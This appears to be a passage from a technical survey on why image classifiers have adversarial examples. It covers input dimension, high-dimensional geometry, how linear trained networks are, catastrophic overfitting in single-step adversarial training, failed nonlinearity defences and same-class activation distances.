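Melamed and colleagues proved that an attacker can exploit the leftovers by perturbing inputs along a single direction that works for all of them. For inputs the network classifies with the smallest margin, the required perturbation length grows no faster than a power of log d, while the length of the input grows like √d. The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units.

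Real images only approximate this condition. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance, and the rest hold the other 5%. Still, Melamed and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with a three-layer network. They reduced MNIST to 32 dimensions, kept the images in the full 784-dimensional space, and shrank the first layer's initial weights. An unrestricted attacker then needed a larger perturbation, while an attacker confined to the data's 32 dimensions needed about the same one as before. L2 regularisation also shrinks the initial weights that remain outside the data's directions. Neither method addresses any vulnerability within those directions.

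Measurements on larger trained networks partly fit the tilting picture. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that adversarial perturbations generally avoid the directions in which the training data vary most. Individually, directions of intermediate variance contributed more to the perturbations than those of the lowest variance.

A single flat, tilted boundary is too simple a model, though. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest to each one. They then repeated the search at right angles to all the directions already found, up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinarily trained network the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. Flat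 boundaries between ten classes would give at most nine such directions. They left the connection between these directions and overfitting to future work.

### Larger copies of the same images

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, made a different correction to the 2014 argument. Goodfellow and colleagues had held the average weight m fixed while n grew. In practice, designers start a network with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep about the same size from layer to layer. For a unit with d inputs, a typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the attacker's shift is

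ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

The shift grows like √d, not like d. But the natural score of such a unit doesn't grow with d, so the ratio of shift to score also grows like √d, as it does with unrelated weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds at the start of training for nearly all the standard feedforward ReLU networks of the time, whatever their layout.

Training could in principle stop the loss gradient from growing with input dimension. "First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and training a convolutional network with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, and vulnerability rose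 with it. Accuracy was unaffected by image size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the gradient's dependence on dimension, and enough of it removed the dependence, but at about that point accuracy began to suffer.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, ran a similar test on MNIST and proved that replacing every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels makes the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier exactly b times larger. It must be at least b times larger because a classifier could average each block back into a single pixel and proceed as before, and the averaging divides the length of any perturbation by at least b. The Euclidean length of the image also grows b times, so the best achievable robustness relative to the image's length is the same at every size.

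The networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained without adversarial examples fell well short of that limit, becoming far more vulnerable as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a network roughly doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem allows.

These results are more consistent with the SVM test than they first appear. All three teams enlarged images without adding information. The extra inputs did no harm to a well-regularised linear model, little or none to adversarially trained networks, and a great deal to networks with ordinary training. In these tests, the extra inputs did harm because of the weights they were given in training.

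### Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

Other arguments rely on concentration of measure rather than on weights or linearity. In a high-dimensional space, almost all the volume tends to lie close to any region that fills half of the space. If half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 is marked, the marked half and everything within a distance of 0.1 along the surface cover about 55% of the sphere in three dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions they cover more than 99.5%, whatever the shape of the marked half. If the marked half is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, nearly every input is close to a misclassified one.

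Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images, whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Consider any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. In the corrected form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a misclassified image with a probability of at least

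1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the space of possible images. If the class were spread evenly over that space, U would be 1, and the probability for ε = 1 would be over 99%. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so in a larger image, a perturbation of the same total length is spread over more pixels and changes each one less. The guarantee is much weaker when the perturbation is limited by its max norm.

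The result depends on U, and a class spread evenly over the input space would consist of random static. Photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this and argued that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. To support this, they compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, with classifiers trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

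Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated image classes are by enclosing each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the input dimension. As n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially if λ stays constant and faster if λ rises. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the geometric mean of the box's sides fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose in the study's other two datasets, from 0.82 to 2.27 and from 1.28 to 2.70.

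A class confined to such a small volume must have a very high density, at least e^(λn). At that density, the formula's lower bound on the probability falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The measured volumes may be too small, because the team had only a few hundred original images for most classes and flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered them to get the 30,000 per class they needed. But the bound is so far below zero that a moderate error in λ wouldn't make it positive.

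The theorem therefore does not show that adversarial examples of photographs are inevitable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Pal, Sulam and Vidal showing that robust classifiers are possible under some conditions. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has an exponentially small volume, and it does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. No one has a practical way to check this separation for real photographs. The volume of a class here is the volume of the images themselves, not of the much larger set of inputs that a network assigns to that class.

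### 192 networks at four resolutions

Because the theory was inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran experiments. They shrank large images to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, so that the same pictures were available at every size. The VegSeed dataset has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

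For each dataset and resolution, they trained four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder already trained on pictures from the web. Each design came in four versions: one with no defence, one with adversarial training, one that cleaned the input with JPEG compression and one that cleaned it with a denoising network. That makes 64 networks per dataset and 192 in all.

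The attack took many gradient steps and stopped as soon as the label changed. The team recorded the distortion at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of the images that the network originally classified correctly. They measured distortion by the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. The table gives this distortion threshold in millionths for the most robust network at each resolution. It also gives the equivalent typical change per pixel value, in brightness steps out of 255.

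| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 (6.6 steps) | 100 (2.6) | 73.6 (2.2) | 43.2 (1.7) |
| Food-30 | 315 (4.5) | 149 (3.1) | 86.5 (2.4) | 56.6 (1.9) |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 (2.2) | 37.5 (1.6) | 6.48 (0.6) | 3.28 (0.5) |

From the smallest size to the largest, the number of inputs, n, grows 39-fold. If the ratio objection held for these networks, the required MSE would stay the same. If the ratio of shift to score grew like √n, the required change per pixel would fall like 1/√n and the MSE like 1/n, a 39-fold drop. The required MSE actually fell about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and 22-fold for ResynthDB. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four sizes, whereas the most robust network changed with resolution on the other two datasets.

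The networks without a defence varied much more. On Food-30 their drops ranged from about 7-fold to 28-fold, and on ResynthDB the undefended ResNet-50 dropped about 130-fold. That is far more than √n scaling would produce, so something besides the number of inputs must contribute. Shrinking a picture erases fine detail, and an image generator's traces may well lie in that detail, so a network trained at 400 × 400 can rely on faint cues that don't exist at 64 × 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suspect that the effect is strongest where a task depends on weak cues. A drawback of shrinking real images is that it changes the available information as well as the dimension, whereas copying pixels changes only the dimension.

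The CLIP models partly control for the effect of training. CLIP's encoder was frozen and resized every image to 224 × 224, so most of the network was identical at all four resolutions. Fooling the undefended CLIP model on Food-30 still took about 6.5 times as much distortion at 64 × 64 as at 400 × 400. An attacker who can alter only a 64 × 64 image has fewer patterns to choose from once the image is enlarged, which alone can make the attack harder.

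Higher resolution also helped attackers who wanted a particular wrong label. Against the most robust networks, forcing a chosen class took, averaged over the classes, about two to four times the MSE of an attack that accepted any mistake. The absolute difference between the two attacks' MSEs shrank with each increase in resolution. This agrees with the estimate by Salvatore and colleagues that ordinary images lie close to every class.

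Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability rises with input dimension in practice, but they leave open whether the cause is the way high-dimensional geometry combines with the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks. The pixel-copying experiments suggest that the networks and their training are responsible, because the best achievable robustness stayed the same while ordinary networks became less robust. These experiments don't show whether the same is true for photographs, where extra pixels add new detail and no one knows how robust the best possible classifier would be.

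## Whether trained networks are linear enough for the argument

The 2014 argument applies to a trained deep network only if the network responds to a small perturbation roughly as a linear model would. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still explains adversarial examples with the linear approximation of the loss and credits Goodfellow and colleagues. Other researchers have measured how linear trained networks are, and their results support or contradict the 2014 paper depending on what "too linear" means.

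### Three readings of "too linear"

The three readings of "linear enough" differ in what they require along the straight line from an image x to its adversarial version x + η. On the same-region reading, the whole line lies within one linear region of a piecewise linear network, so the class scores change at a constant rate along it. On the constant-gradient reading, the line may cross many regions, but the gradient is nearly the same in all of them, so the linear approximation behind FGSM is roughly accurate. On the rising-loss reading, the gradient may vary a great deal, as long as the loss keeps rising along the attack direction until the label changes.

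For example, if the line is divided into five parts of length 1, the wrong class might gain on the right one at rates of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which fit all three readings. Rates of 2, 2.1, 1.9, 2 and 2.1 rule out a single region but leave the gradient nearly constant. Rates of 2, 9, 1, 6 and 3 fit only the rising-loss reading, because the total gain is 21 and the starting rate predicts 10.

The 2014 derivation needs the gradient to stay constant as the input is perturbed. The success of FGSM on ordinary networks supports only the claim that the loss rises in the direction of the perturbation. PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, often outperforms FGSM, and this is evidence against a constant gradient.

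### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tests the same-region reading directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds every linear piece of a network along a given line. Along a straight line, the weighted sum of a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If the sum is −1 at the original image and 3 at the adversarial example, it crosses zero a quarter of the way along, and the ReLU switches on there. The crossing points of all the units divide the line into pieces on which the layer is exactly linear. The layer maps each piece to another straight segment, so the algorithm repeats the procedure on every segment at each later layer.

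A network can have far too many linear regions to list, but a single line crosses relatively few of them. ExactLine often finds those in seconds, even on networks with more than 60,000 units. Along the line from an all-black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, three convolutional networks still had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces.

The line from an image to its adversarial version is much shorter. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined such lines on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using FGSM examples that the network misclassified, and found that they also crossed many pieces. They then compared each line with one in a random direction. In one set of comparisons on ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of pieces per unit of length on the FGSM line to that on the random line was 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so roughly a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more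 pieces per unit of length than the random lines.

This refutes the same-region reading for the networks tested. It doesn't settle the constant-gradient reading, because the number of pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them, and a thousand short pieces with nearly equal slopes can form an almost straight line.

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the way, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was more than 250%. If the error is the length of the difference between the two gradients, reversing the gradient without changing its length would produce an error of only 200%, so the gradient must typically have grown as well as turned. A few images with tiny starting gradients can greatly raise an average of relative errors, so the typical error may be smaller. Even so, the result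 is strong evidence against the constant-gradient reading for ordinarily trained networks.

Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion is too strong if the assumption is only that the loss rises far enough along the attack direction. Their experiment could not have refuted that assumption, because they chose examples on which FGSM had already worked. However, the 2014 argument's arithmetic is unreliable for these networks, because the gradient at the image is not enough to predict how far the loss will rise. The shift that the linear formula predicts may therefore be badly wrong.

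### Networks with random weights

The best theoretical support for the 2014 explanation comes from networks that nobody has trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k.

Here ψ is the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and the weights are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The label is the sign of f(x). A random network has no correct answers, so an adversarial example is a nearby input for which f has the opposite sign.

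For an input of length √d, with high probability the output f(x) has size about 1 or less, the gradient has length about 1, and the gradient barely changes within any distance much shorter than √d. A step of constant length along or against the gradient is therefore enough to reverse the output's sign. This step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 2% for an input with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

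For ReLU units, the proof requires the number of hidden units to be somewhat larger than d (of order d log² d) but far below exponential in d. The lower limit is much weaker for smooth units. In the ReLU case, a single direction also works for every input, like the perturbations that fool real networks on many images at once.

In ReLU networks of this kind, the constant-gradient reading can also hold where the same-region reading fails. With d = 3,072 and k = 200,000, for example, a step of length 1 switches about 0.6% of the units on or off, so it crosses more than 1,100 boundaries between regions. The gradient still changes by only about 11% of its length, because each unit supplies a tiny part of it and the changes point in unrelated directions.

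Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks. For a fixed number of layers, they proved that a step along the gradient reverses the sign with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the step relative to the input is at most

c√(log(1/δ) / d),

where c depends only on the number of layers. Their proof follows a small ball of inputs through the network and shows that the gradient stays nearly constant across it. The narrowest layers matter most, because they limit how many dimensions the ball can occupy further on.

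This theorem applies only in the limit of very wide layers, far beyond any network that someone could build. The proof assumes that no layer is narrower than (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D the largest width and C an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, C = 1 and D = 1,000, that minimum is about 10²⁰¹. Bubeck and colleagues found some experimental support for the same behaviour in deeper random networks. It does not extend to every depth, however, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that when the number of layers grows as a power of the input dimension, a random network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

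Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The theorems show that near-linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples in random networks, whose weights do not depend on the data. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves near-linearity. In the case that Melamed and colleagues studied, part of the random network does survive, because training does not change the weights at right angles to the data. But the gradient error of 250% suggests that ordinary training destroys much of the near-linearity.

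### How single-step training fails

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) uses a measure called gradient alignment, which can track linearity during training. It is the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a copy randomly perturbed within the budget. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout and about 0 if the two gradients are at right angles. It does not measure changes in the gradient's length.

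Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255. Its alignment was 0.85 before training. Training went well for about 23 passes through the data. Just before it failed, the alignment was 0.95, and the network classified 43.5% of images correctly under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. The constant-gradient reading was thus nearly true of this network, yet the network was far more robust than an ordinarily trained one, whose accuracy such attacks reduce to almost zero.

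Then, within one pass, the alignment fell to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7%. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and Pan later observed the same pattern. Even the rising-loss reading fails here, because for most images the full FGSM step ends at a point that the network classifies correctly, although it misclassifies other points within the budget.

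Tramèr and colleagues (2018) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why single-step training can leave a network vulnerable. The training loss can be low either because the network resists strong perturbations or because FGSM produces only weak ones. Slight curvature in the loss near each training image is enough to make the gradient a poor guide to harmful perturbations, while others within the allowed size remain as harmful as before.

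Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the mechanism in another network that collapsed, one with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become a variant of an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. On an unaltered image its weighted sums were mostly negative, so most of its ReLU units were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, and the gradient then came largely from units that had been off at the original image. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify any such filter in the deep network.

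One popular remedy starts FGSM from a randomly perturbed image. Its inventors thought it helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued it helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. Accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from the random start and well above the 36.35% from the full step. The random start also only moved the problem to larger budgets, and at 10/255 training with it ended in zero accuracy.

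They then added a penalty to the training loss, called GradAlign, that grows as alignment falls. The penalty keeps the loss close to linear, so FGSM continues to find nearly the worst perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, and brought single-step training close to ten-step PGD training. Training with the penalty took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the penalty was unnecessary at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 because plain FGSM training did not collapse.

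Later work has mostly looked for ways to prevent the collapse with less computation. *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (Rocamora et al., 2024) introduced a penalty called ELLE. It picks a random point between two randomly perturbed copies of an image, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at that point and the value given by linear interpolation between the two copies' losses. This avoids the slow step in GradAlign, which has to differentiate the gradient itself. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, reports that ELLE also reduces the collapse when perturbation budgets are large and training runs are long.

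*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the FGSM step and keeps the loss the same. The paper links the collapse to gradients that concentrate on a few pixels, and it replaces FGSM's equal changes with changes that are larger where the gradient is larger. This reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and took 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. The same recipe with the usual FGSM step reached 49.34% in two runs but collapsed in a third, so one successful run is weak evidence that a single-step method avoids collapse.

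### Straight losses and shallow slopes

GradAlign is an aid to adversarial training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, went further and used linearity in place of adversarial examples. They measured the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |J(x + η) − J(x) − η·∇ₓJ(x)|, over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

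It follows directly that, for every perturbation in the budget,

|J(x + η) − J(x)| ≤ |η·∇ₓJ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term on the right measures how steep the loss is, and the second measures how far it departs from a straight line. A network is safe if both are small. The 2014 argument concerns the first term, which can be as large as ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁ even when the second is zero. A network with a linear loss is therefore vulnerable only if that loss is also steep.

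Qin and colleagues measured γ in networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was on the order of 10, much larger than the loss of 2.3 that a model would get by guessing among ten classes, and robust accuracy was zero. With four, eight or sixteen steps, γ was on the order of 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

They then trained networks with a penalty on both terms, which they called the local linearity regulariser. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their best network had a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training on the same architecture. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 47.0% and 39.7%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. With a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, the robust accuracy of both networks fell to about 6%, and the regularised one was much less accurate on unaltered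 images.

Weak attacks also gave a more accurate estimate of robustness for the regularised networks than for the adversarially trained ones. When Qin and colleagues strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by 5.64 percentage points, while the regularised network's fell by 2.18. We would expect this if the regularised network's gradient is more reliable.

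One experiment penalised γ alone, without the steepness term, and used two gradient steps to find the worst violation. The network reached 44.5% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training with two steps reached 0%. This seems at first to contradict the 2014 paper, because making the network more linear made it more robust.

However, the penalty applies to the loss, which is curved even when the class scores are linear. In a logistic regression model with a margin of 3, an attack that lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 2 raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.313. The gradient predicts a rise to only 0.143, so γ is 0.17 even though the score is linear. If smaller weights reduce the attack's reach to 0.2 and the margin stays at 3, γ falls to about 0.001. A penalty on γ therefore discourages any large change in the scores, including the linear changes that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial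 examples.

Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this. For the usual softmax loss, the steepness term is at most

√(2(γ + r) / p),

where p is the probability of the correct label and r is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Their regulariser thus flattens the loss as well as straightening it, and its success does not show which of the two provides the robustness.

The two properties go together in other networks too. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applies ELLE's measure to 10,000 ImageNet images. The error was about a hundred times smaller in both an adversarially trained network and a network trained with a penalty only on the length of the gradient than in an ordinary network. Since the measure squares the departure from a straight line, the departure was about ten times smaller. Penalising only the length of the gradient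 was enough to make the loss more nearly linear. The adversarially trained network was more robust than the gradient-penalised one and had a smaller error.

These measurements concern the loss, but robust networks also seem to be more linear in their class scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in robustly trained networks. Some were trained with PGD and others with DiffAI, which lowers a guaranteed upper limit on the loss across the whole budget. The reduction was larger with DiffAI. They did not know whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or a third factor causes both.

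*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) gives a partial answer. It defines local complexity as the average density of region boundaries near the data after a little random noise is added to each unit's constant. A unit adds more to this density if its weighted sum is close to zero and changes steeply with the input, so local complexity reflects slope as well as the number of boundaries. Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity limits a network's total variation, which is roughly how steeply the output changes on average over the data. They connect this result with a 2024 experiment by Humayun and colleagues, in which the number of regions near the data dropped late in training as robustness improved. The theorem makes the connection plausible but does not guarantee robustness, because total variation is an average and an attacker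 looks for the worst direction.

Networks whose losses are similarly straight can still differ in robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the format of MNIST, using PGD examples with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The two kinds of network differed substantially in robust accuracy, but during an attack their losses rose in much the same way, and their gradients kept their direction about equally well from one step to the next. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished them better. The study covers only one small design, but its result fits the inequality above, in which straightness is one of two terms.

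### Defences built on nonlinearity

The 2014 RBF network gave some support to the idea that nonlinearity protects a network, and two later defences were attempts to apply that idea to more practical models.

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to operate in the saturated range of their units, where small changes in the weighted sum have almost no effect on the output. They took the idea from nonlinear processing in the branches of biological neurons. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the method penalizes each unit in proportion to the distance between its weighted sum and the nearest flat part of its response. Nayebi and Ganguli reported state-of-the-art results against gradient-based attacks on MNIST, although the networks had never seen an adversarial example in training. The networks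 also resisted iterated attacks.

Within weeks, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) showed that the attacks had failed for a numerical reason. A sigmoid unit with output s has a slope of s(1 − s). When its weighted sum is 20, s differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this difference away, so the computed slope is exactly zero and an attack that uses the gradient has no direction to follow. Brendel and Bethge stabilised the calculation with a simple trick, and the same kind of attack then succeeded efficiently, which showed that the networks still had adversarial examples close to their inputs.

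Goodfellow co-authored the second defence, *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018). It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one level to the next, so the network's response to a pixel no longer has to be close to linear. Combined with adversarial training, it raised the reported CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack then known from 50.00% to 79.16%. The paper also presented evidence that the networks had learned less linear boundaries between classes.

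A step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker cannot use its gradient directly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by substituting a smooth function for the thermometer encoding when they computed the gradient. Against this attack, a network with the encoding alone was no more robust than a standard one. A network with both the encoding and adversarial training was less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

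Both defences failed in much the same way as single-step training. In all three cases, the network became less linear, which made its gradient useless to a particular attack, but the adversarial examples remained and a better attack could find them. These failures do not rule out a robust nonlinear model, and the RBF network's low confidence on its mistakes was not caused by rounding.

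## Distances between same-class activations: what was measured and what their size means

While the linear explanation concerns one image and its altered copy, the 2019 claim rests on distances between different images of the same class.

### Four datasets, four networks

Jia and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two non-image datasets from AceKG, a large database of academic papers, authors and venues. FOS-CS-5 covers five subfields of computer science, and GOOGLE-8 covers eight subject categories from Google Scholar. An algorithm called DeepWalk turned each paper, author or venue into a list of 64 numbers that reflects its connections to the others. Jia and colleagues drew 60,000 of these lists at random for each dataset.

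For each dataset they trained one network with four fully connected layers of 1,024 units, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. For comparison, they trained three simpler classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by the most similar training examples.

| Dataset | Network, training accuracy | Network, test accuracy | Best simpler method, test accuracy |
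|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| FOS-CS-5 | 79.7% | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| GOOGLE-8 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 95.5% |

These networks are weak, and on three of the four datasets the nearest-neighbour method classified new inputs better than they did. The CIFAR-10 network had largely memorised its training images and got fewer than half of the test images right, whereas a modern network with ordinary training gets about 95%. Jia and colleagues acknowledged the overfitting but thought the activations were still worth studying because the network classified its training data well. They did not test convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and left them to future work.

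### Longer distances, and a peak that moves left

For every class and layer, Jia and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance between each pair of activation vectors and plotted the distances in a histogram. A class of 5,000 images has about 12.5 million pairs. They published the histograms for one class per dataset, from the raw input to the fourth layer, and reported that the other classes looked very similar.

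The histograms generally had a single peak, which Jia and colleagues took to mean that a class does not break up into small, distant clusters. The distances grew in deeper layers, with the scale of the horizontal axis rising "almost exponentially", and the researchers linked this growth to adversarial examples. But the peak also moved left from layer to layer, which they read as a sign that vectors of the same class tend to get closer together, "though in different metric".

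Both observations can be true because each layer's histogram has its own horizontal scale. Suppose each axis runs from zero to the largest distance in that layer. If the typical distance is 10 and the largest is 20, the peak is in the middle. If a deeper layer has a typical distance of 50 and a largest distance of 200, its peak is only a quarter of the way along, so the peak has moved left even though the typical distance is five times as large.

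On this reading, a shift to the left means that most pairs have become close compared with the most distant pairs. A few unusual images with very large activations could cause this shift. The distances are also measured only within the same class, so the shift can't show whether the cats have moved closer together relative to their distance from the trucks.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence on that question. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Jia and colleagues built an approximate hull for each class at each layer and assigned every test input to the class with the nearest hull. On CIFAR-10, this method classified 52.2% of test images correctly at the first layer and 49.4% at the fourth. Accuracy changed even less between these layers on the other three datasets, and on GOOGLE-8 it rose.

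Multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number does not change which hull is nearest, so the method's accuracy does not depend on the layer's scale. The distances grew almost exponentially, but the classes remained about as easy to tell apart. These results cover only ordinary test inputs, because Jia and colleagues did not run attacks or measure robustness.

### Why a widely spread class is far from every other class

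Jia and colleagues also averaged the distances between vectors of different classes. Their example was the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where the class with the largest same-class distances was also relatively far from all the other classes. In general, same-class and between-class distances rose together. They called the reason an interesting question for future work.

Much of the relationship follows from arithmetic. Let S_A and S_B be the mean squared same-class distances of classes A and B, and let D be the distance between the two classes' average vectors. The mean squared distance between a member of A and a member of B is then

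½S_A + ½S_B + D².

If S_A is 100, S_B is 60 and D² is 20, the formula gives 50 + 30 + 20 = 100. If class A spreads out until S_A is 140, the result rises to 120, although neither average has moved. The formula is exact for squared distances. Jia and colleagues averaged plain distances, which behave similarly when most pairs are about equally far apart.

Two classes can therefore have a large between-class distance without being well separated. In the example, the spread of the two classes accounts for 80 of the original 100. Measuring separation requires D or the distance from each class to the boundary between them.

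From these patterns, Jia and colleagues hypothesized that the classes lie on concentric spheres in activation space, each class on its own sphere, and that classes on larger spheres have larger same-class distances. They did not report the radii, so this remains a conjecture.

This hypothesis would explain the positive relationship, though. Two vectors of length r with an angle θ between them are 2r sin(θ/2) apart. If the angles are similar in every class, a class with activation vectors twice as long has same-class distances twice as large. A class's spread would then mostly reflect how strongly the network's units respond to it.

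### How layers multiply distances

The growth with depth has a simple explanation. Call the factor by which a layer changes the distance between two inputs its gain for that pair. If two photographs of cats have activation vectors 4 apart at one layer and 12 apart at the next, the gain is 3. The distance at layer k is the distance d₀ between the inputs multiplied by all the gains so far:

dₖ = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₖ × d₀.

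Four gains of 3 make the distance 81 times larger, and four gains of 0.5 make it 16 times smaller. In any network whose gains stay at a similar level above 1, the distance will grow exponentially.

The weights set an upper limit on the gain. A layer's constants cancel when we subtract one activation vector from another, and a ReLU never increases a difference. For instance, it turns 0.7 and −0.2, which are 0.9 apart, into 0.7 and 0. The gain is therefore at most ‖Wₖ‖, the norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. For an input x and a perturbation η, the change in the network's scores f then satisfies

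‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × ‖η‖₂,

where L is the number of layers.

Szegedy and colleagues used this product as their limit in 2013. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers they calculated norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4, which gives a product of about 790,000. AlexNet's pooling layers can't lengthen a difference, and its normalisation layers have a separate limit. Szegedy and colleagues noted that instability can begin in the first layer, whose norm is above 1. They also pointed out that a large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though they can't exist if it is small enough. They suggested penalising the norms during training.

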